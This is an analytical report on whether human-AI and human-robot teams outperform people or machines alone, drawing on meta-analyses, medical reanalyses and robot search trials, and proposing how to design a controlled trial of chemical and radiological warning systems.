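| Condition | Team compared with the better solo performer (g) |
|---|---|
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not significantly different from zero |
| The designers gave people and AI separate parts of the task | +0.22, not significantly different from zero |

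Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the first two conditions with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both in classifying pictures of birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. On the bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

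Deciding whether an alarm is real is a choice between fixed options, and on such tasks teams tended to do worse than the better of the person or the machine alone. An officer who knows what the freight yard stores might still outperform a classifier that has only a spectrum, but the mechanic on the perimeter probably would not. Drafting a survey plan is closer to creating something, so the officer and the software might do better together on that than on judging the alarm.

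In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so the evidence for doing so was limited. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Confidence figures did help the cadets working with the scouting robot, who scored 85% with the figures and 69% without them. The robot alone scored 80%. No cadets searched without a robot, so the experiment could not compare the teams with people working alone.

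Comparing a team's score with the higher of the two solo scores is slightly unfair to teams, because in a small experiment the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck. This probably explains only part of the gap. It cannot explain why teams gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

### Does stronger AI change the result?

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new experiments appear. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the 2024 analysis.

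Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding unusual experiments changed the second figure to −0.20. Peer review takes months, so most of the models in these papers are probably weaker than the best ones now available. Still, the arithmetic of overruling gives no reason to expect stronger models alone to make synergy more common.

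Most researchers still leave out the machine-only arm. Vaccaro and colleagues could measure augmentation in 451 experiments, but synergy in only 54. Those 54 may differ from the rest in other ways.

In the new data, both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over the person alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. These are associations across very different experiments, and researchers who divided the work may have designed better systems in other respects. The automated pipeline could also have misread papers. The study's own researchers did the human checks, which covered only 30 papers at each stage.

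*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revises the 2024 result in another way. It re-examines the 74 papers behind that analysis and records, among other things, whether participants found out if their decisions had been correct. It concludes that this feedback, especially when combined with explanations from the AI, is a promising way to increase synergy, although few experiments had set out to test it. In CBRN defence, such feedback has to come mainly from drills.

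The seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed show where the gains and losses arise. Doctors made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final diagnosis. The last two columns show the number of cases in which a doctor disagreed with the AI and kept the original diagnosis.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer and was right | Kept own answer and was wrong |
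|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors and AI together outperformed either alone in the last three studies, where the doctors were at least slightly better than the AI and were mostly right when they kept their own answer over the AI's. In the other four, the AI was better, and doctors who kept their own answer were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

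The counts suggest instead that doctors in the four failures lost more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. Doctors who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 9% to 15% of the cases where the AI was wrong, while those who were wrong at first kept their answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where the AI was right. Telling them to challenge the AI more often would therefore have made the results worse.

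The reanalysis was not a controlled experiment, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real AI, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, both found synergy, but two studies are too few to show whether that was more than chance.

### Robots that search with and without an operator

The same question applies to robots, because an operator can redirect them as well as judge what they find. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied it in 16 search missions adapted from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams of robots explored tunnels, caves and underground buildings. The robots came from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which had finished second in the contest's final on a tie-break.

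Four of the missions were earlier hour-long cave runs, in which the operators steered the robots by hand for less than 4% of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage without them. The researchers then ran a controlled comparison of 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane. In each, three or four ground robots looked for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a dummy survivor. In six missions, an operator could redirect the robots at any time. In the other six, the robots chose where to go and the operator could only confirm what they had found.

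| Measure | Operator could redirect the robots | Robots explored by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to the submitted report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |

Operators who could redirect the robots found more, and their robots covered about 11% more ground. However, they reported each find more slowly because they had more to do, and they rated the work as more demanding.

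Most of the difference in finds comes from one pair of missions. On the second day's course, a new obstacle left a gap that the robots could not easily get through alone, and they found 7 objects while the operator's team found 14. Across the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 74 out of 80. The figure of 81 apparently includes two objects that the operator reported just after time ran out. The operator therefore helped mainly by getting the robots past a place where they were stuck.

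Operators could also do harm by intervening. One recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators distrusted the robots, took over, and made them roll over and break. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they would intervene less often in future.

The comparison had no true machine-only arm, because the detection software gave so many false alarms that a person had to confirm every find, even when the robots explored by themselves. There was no person-only arm either, so the results do not show whether a few people on foot would have found the objects sooner. Both operators were experts with about 100 runs of experience. The operator's mission always came first, which could have affected how quickly the same person confirmed objects on the second run.

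The result applies better to driving the robot than to detection. A freight yard full of wreckage has narrow gaps, and a crew that can get a robot through one may complete a survey it would otherwise have to abandon. An operator can confirm a helmet from a photograph but can seldom confirm a gas reading that way, and none of the objects in the 12 missions was a chemical or radioactive source. The researchers had also placed radio relays around the course beforehand, which no one would have done on the river line.

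### A dirty-bomb search in Idaho

The CBRN experiment closest to this question took place in an abandoned building at Idaho National Laboratory. Bruemmer, Nielsen and Gertman (2008), in *How Training and Experience Affect the Benefits of Autonomy*, asked 18 specialists to find two sealed radioactive sources with a small tracked robot. The specialists sat in a trailer outside and marked the sources' locations on a floor plan that was deliberately only about 80% correct.

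Each participant searched three times, with the sources in new places and the order of the controls varied. In one search they drove the robot by joystick, using a video picture and a radiation meter. In another they also had a map that the robot drew as it moved, with the radiation readings marked on it. In the third they moved a target on the map, and the robot planned its own route to it. The average score for locating the sources rose from 14.2 without the map to 15.5 with it, and to 17.7 when the robot planned the route. Scores between 18 and 20 counted as excellent.

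The benefit of the extra autonomy depended on the operator's experience. Members of civil support teams, who knew how to respond to dirty bombs but had never used a robot, improved from 10.2 to 17.8. Bomb disposal specialists, who had driven the same type of robot on operations, were good with the joystick and gained less. Nuclear engineers, who had experience of neither, hardly improved. The autonomy seems to have made up for a lack of driving skill but not for a lack of search experience.

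Nielsen, Few and Athey (2008), in *Using Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction to Bound Performance in a Search Task*, later separated careful searches from quick ones by having three researchers sort drawings of the robot's path. Careful searches averaged 1,305 seconds with the joystick and 882 with the target, or 32% less. Quick searches took about the same time with either. The slowest search took about 30 minutes with the joystick and 18 with the target. This reduction matters to a commander who has to plan around whichever operator is on shift.

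These results compare one kind of human-robot team with another. Nobody searched the building on foot with a hand-held meter, and the robot never searched by itself. Nielsen and colleagues report an Army engineer officer, Lieutenant Colonel Boyd, as saying that soldiers tolerate robots because they reduce the chance that someone will die, but that a robot otherwise takes more soldiers and more time than doing the job without one. If he was right, the robot made the search slower but was worth using for the crew's safety. Measuring how much slower would require a comparison with people searching without a robot.

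### The events at Aberdeen and Camp Dawson

Recent American field events have included more equipment but made fewer comparisons. Nino reports that at the September 2025 test of seven systems at Aberdeen, the organisers gathered the 27 soldiers' views mainly through debriefings and surveys, and each system's managers collected their own data. There is no report of soldiers doing the same missions with older equipment, or of any system running without soldiers.

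Surveys are useful for finding problems such as a confusing screen or a battery that operators can't change while wearing gloves, but they are poor evidence of performance. In the scouting-robot experiments, for example, cadets followed a robot they said they distrusted.

A larger, week-long event followed in March 2026 at Camp Dawson, West Virginia. Bunja (2026), in *JSTO's SCOUT 26 Forges Future of CBRN Defense*, reports that more than 100 service members, scientists and company staff took part. JSTO is the Pentagon's Joint Science and Technology Office for chemical and biological defence. Service members used 18 prototypes in three live scenarios: a drone that dropped an unknown chemical on a supply point, radioactive hazards that blocked a route, and a combined attack on a mock port. They also commented on 16 earlier-stage concepts.

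The programme manager, Joel Schleicher, said that SCOUT had become a thorough experiment instead of a showcase. The scenarios would suit an experiment well, since a second crew could face the same problems without the prototypes. But Bunja mentions no such crew and gives no count of missed hazards or false warnings. One part of the event did have a measurable goal. Fifteen specialists tried to create a genetic test for a new biological threat in under ten hours, but Bunja does not say whether they succeeded.

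| Work | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho dirty-bomb search, 2008 | No | No | Yes, with three kinds of control |
| Brisbane robot missions, 2022 | No | Only in part, because a person confirmed each find | Yes |
| Aberdeen, 2025 | None reported | None reported | Yes, without published performance figures |
| SCOUT 26, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Yes, without published performance figures |

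No public CBRN trial appears to have compared people alone, machines alone and the two together, although a classified or little-known one might exist. The Pentagon's tests of JWARN measured only operators using the software. Its detector tests measured the instrument more than the crew, and the latest results are classified. Published studies have not tested tools such as ERNIE and the human spectroscopists who read difficult spectra on the same cases, both separately and together.

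### The trial that is missing

Such a trial could be run on an existing test range. The first difficulty is defining the person-only arm, because people cannot safely assess a nerve agent without sensors. A fair trial would give the crew the same sensor readings as the software, along with a map, the ATP-45 templates and a radio, but no software to combine the readings or suggest an answer. If the crew had fewer sensors, the trial would compare equipment instead of judgement.

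In the machine-only arm, the software would send warnings under a preset rule. In the team arm, a crew could approve, change or stop the warnings the software proposes. The testers could add a fourth arm based on the division of work described earlier, in which software immediately warns units near the release and an officer handles warnings to those further away. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some reason to expect that arrangement to perform better than having an officer review every warning.

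The testers could often get the machine-only result without separate runs by recording what the software would have sent before the crew changed it. This works only while the crew's actions don't affect the readings. Once an officer sends a drone to a new place, the software receives data it would not have had by itself, so the machine-only test needs its own runs.

Crews would work through a random mixture of simulant releases and blank runs, some of the blank runs with harmless smoke or exhaust. Most runs should be blank, or crews will learn to expect an attack each time. Neither the crews nor the observers beside them should know which runs are blank. The release team would also have to drive out and set up its equipment on blank runs, so that nobody could identify a release by seeing the truck leave.

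Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, offer a good model for other trials. They compared joystick control of a robot, autonomous driving to destinations the operator chose, and a system that let the operator switch between the two. All 24 participants first passed a driving test, then used all three systems in varied order so that practice and tiredness would not favour one of them. At set points, the researchers added noise to the robot's sensor or gave the operator a mental puzzle. The switchable system did better than the others in some circumstances. A CBRN trial could likewise feed the software an outdated wind reading in some runs and give the officer a second attack to deal with in others. This would show whether the officer could compensate for the software's errors, and the software for the officer's divided attention.

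Three measures matter most:

- Misses: the share of releases for which an endangered unit got no warning before the cloud arrived.
- False warnings: how many the crew or software sent per hour without a release, and how many safe units put on protective gear as a result.
- Time: how long the warning took to reach the unit, counted from the release.

The testers have to analyse time and errors together. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) plans an operator's workload using a model in which accuracy rises with the time allowed for a decision, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A crew could therefore appear more accurate than the software just by taking longer. For the maintenance company two kilometres from the freight yard, a correct answer after eight minutes comes too late and counts as a miss.

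The commander should also decide before the trial how much worse a miss is than a false warning, because anyone who set that ratio afterwards could choose which side wins. Suppose the software misses 2 releases and sends 30 false warnings, while the team misses 3 and sends 5. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false warning, the software's total loss is 130 and the team's is 155, so the software does better. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the losses are 70 and 65, so the team does better.

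### How many releases it would take

Even a perfect result in a small trial leaves a lot of doubt. If a team's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all of n independent releases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A team that detects all 30 releases in a trial could still fail to warn of nearly one attack in ten, because the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 releases without a miss.

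Showing that one arm of a trial is better than another is harder still. If one arm catches 95% of releases and another 90%, testers would need about 435 releases in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the rate of false warnings requires long periods with no release. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100 hours, a crew or program would have to run for about 300 of these hours without a false warning.

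Testing the software and the team on the same releases reduces the number of releases needed, because their results can differ only when the crew overrules the software. If a crew overruled it nine times and was right in eight, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 4% of the time if each overruling were equally likely to be right or wrong. But if the crew seldom overrules the software, collecting nine such cases may take hundreds of runs.

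Recordings could supply many of those runs. Testers could play back earlier releases to crews in a command post, as the JUPITR team did in Korea, and repeat the playback hundreds of times if necessary. A smaller number of live releases would then show whether crews behave the same way with real equipment in the open. Recordings can't test how well a mechanic decides where to hold the detector.

Adding more releases to a trial would not reproduce the long quiet periods before a real attack. Testers can measure hit and false alarm rates on the range and use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real at a lower base rate. This is reasonable for software with a fixed threshold, but a crew's threshold shifts with its expectations, and people in a week-long trial expect something to happen. The trial would therefore probably overstate how readily a crew would act after a year of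 false alarms. A few unannounced simulant releases near units on routine duty would give a better estimate, if a commander would permit them.
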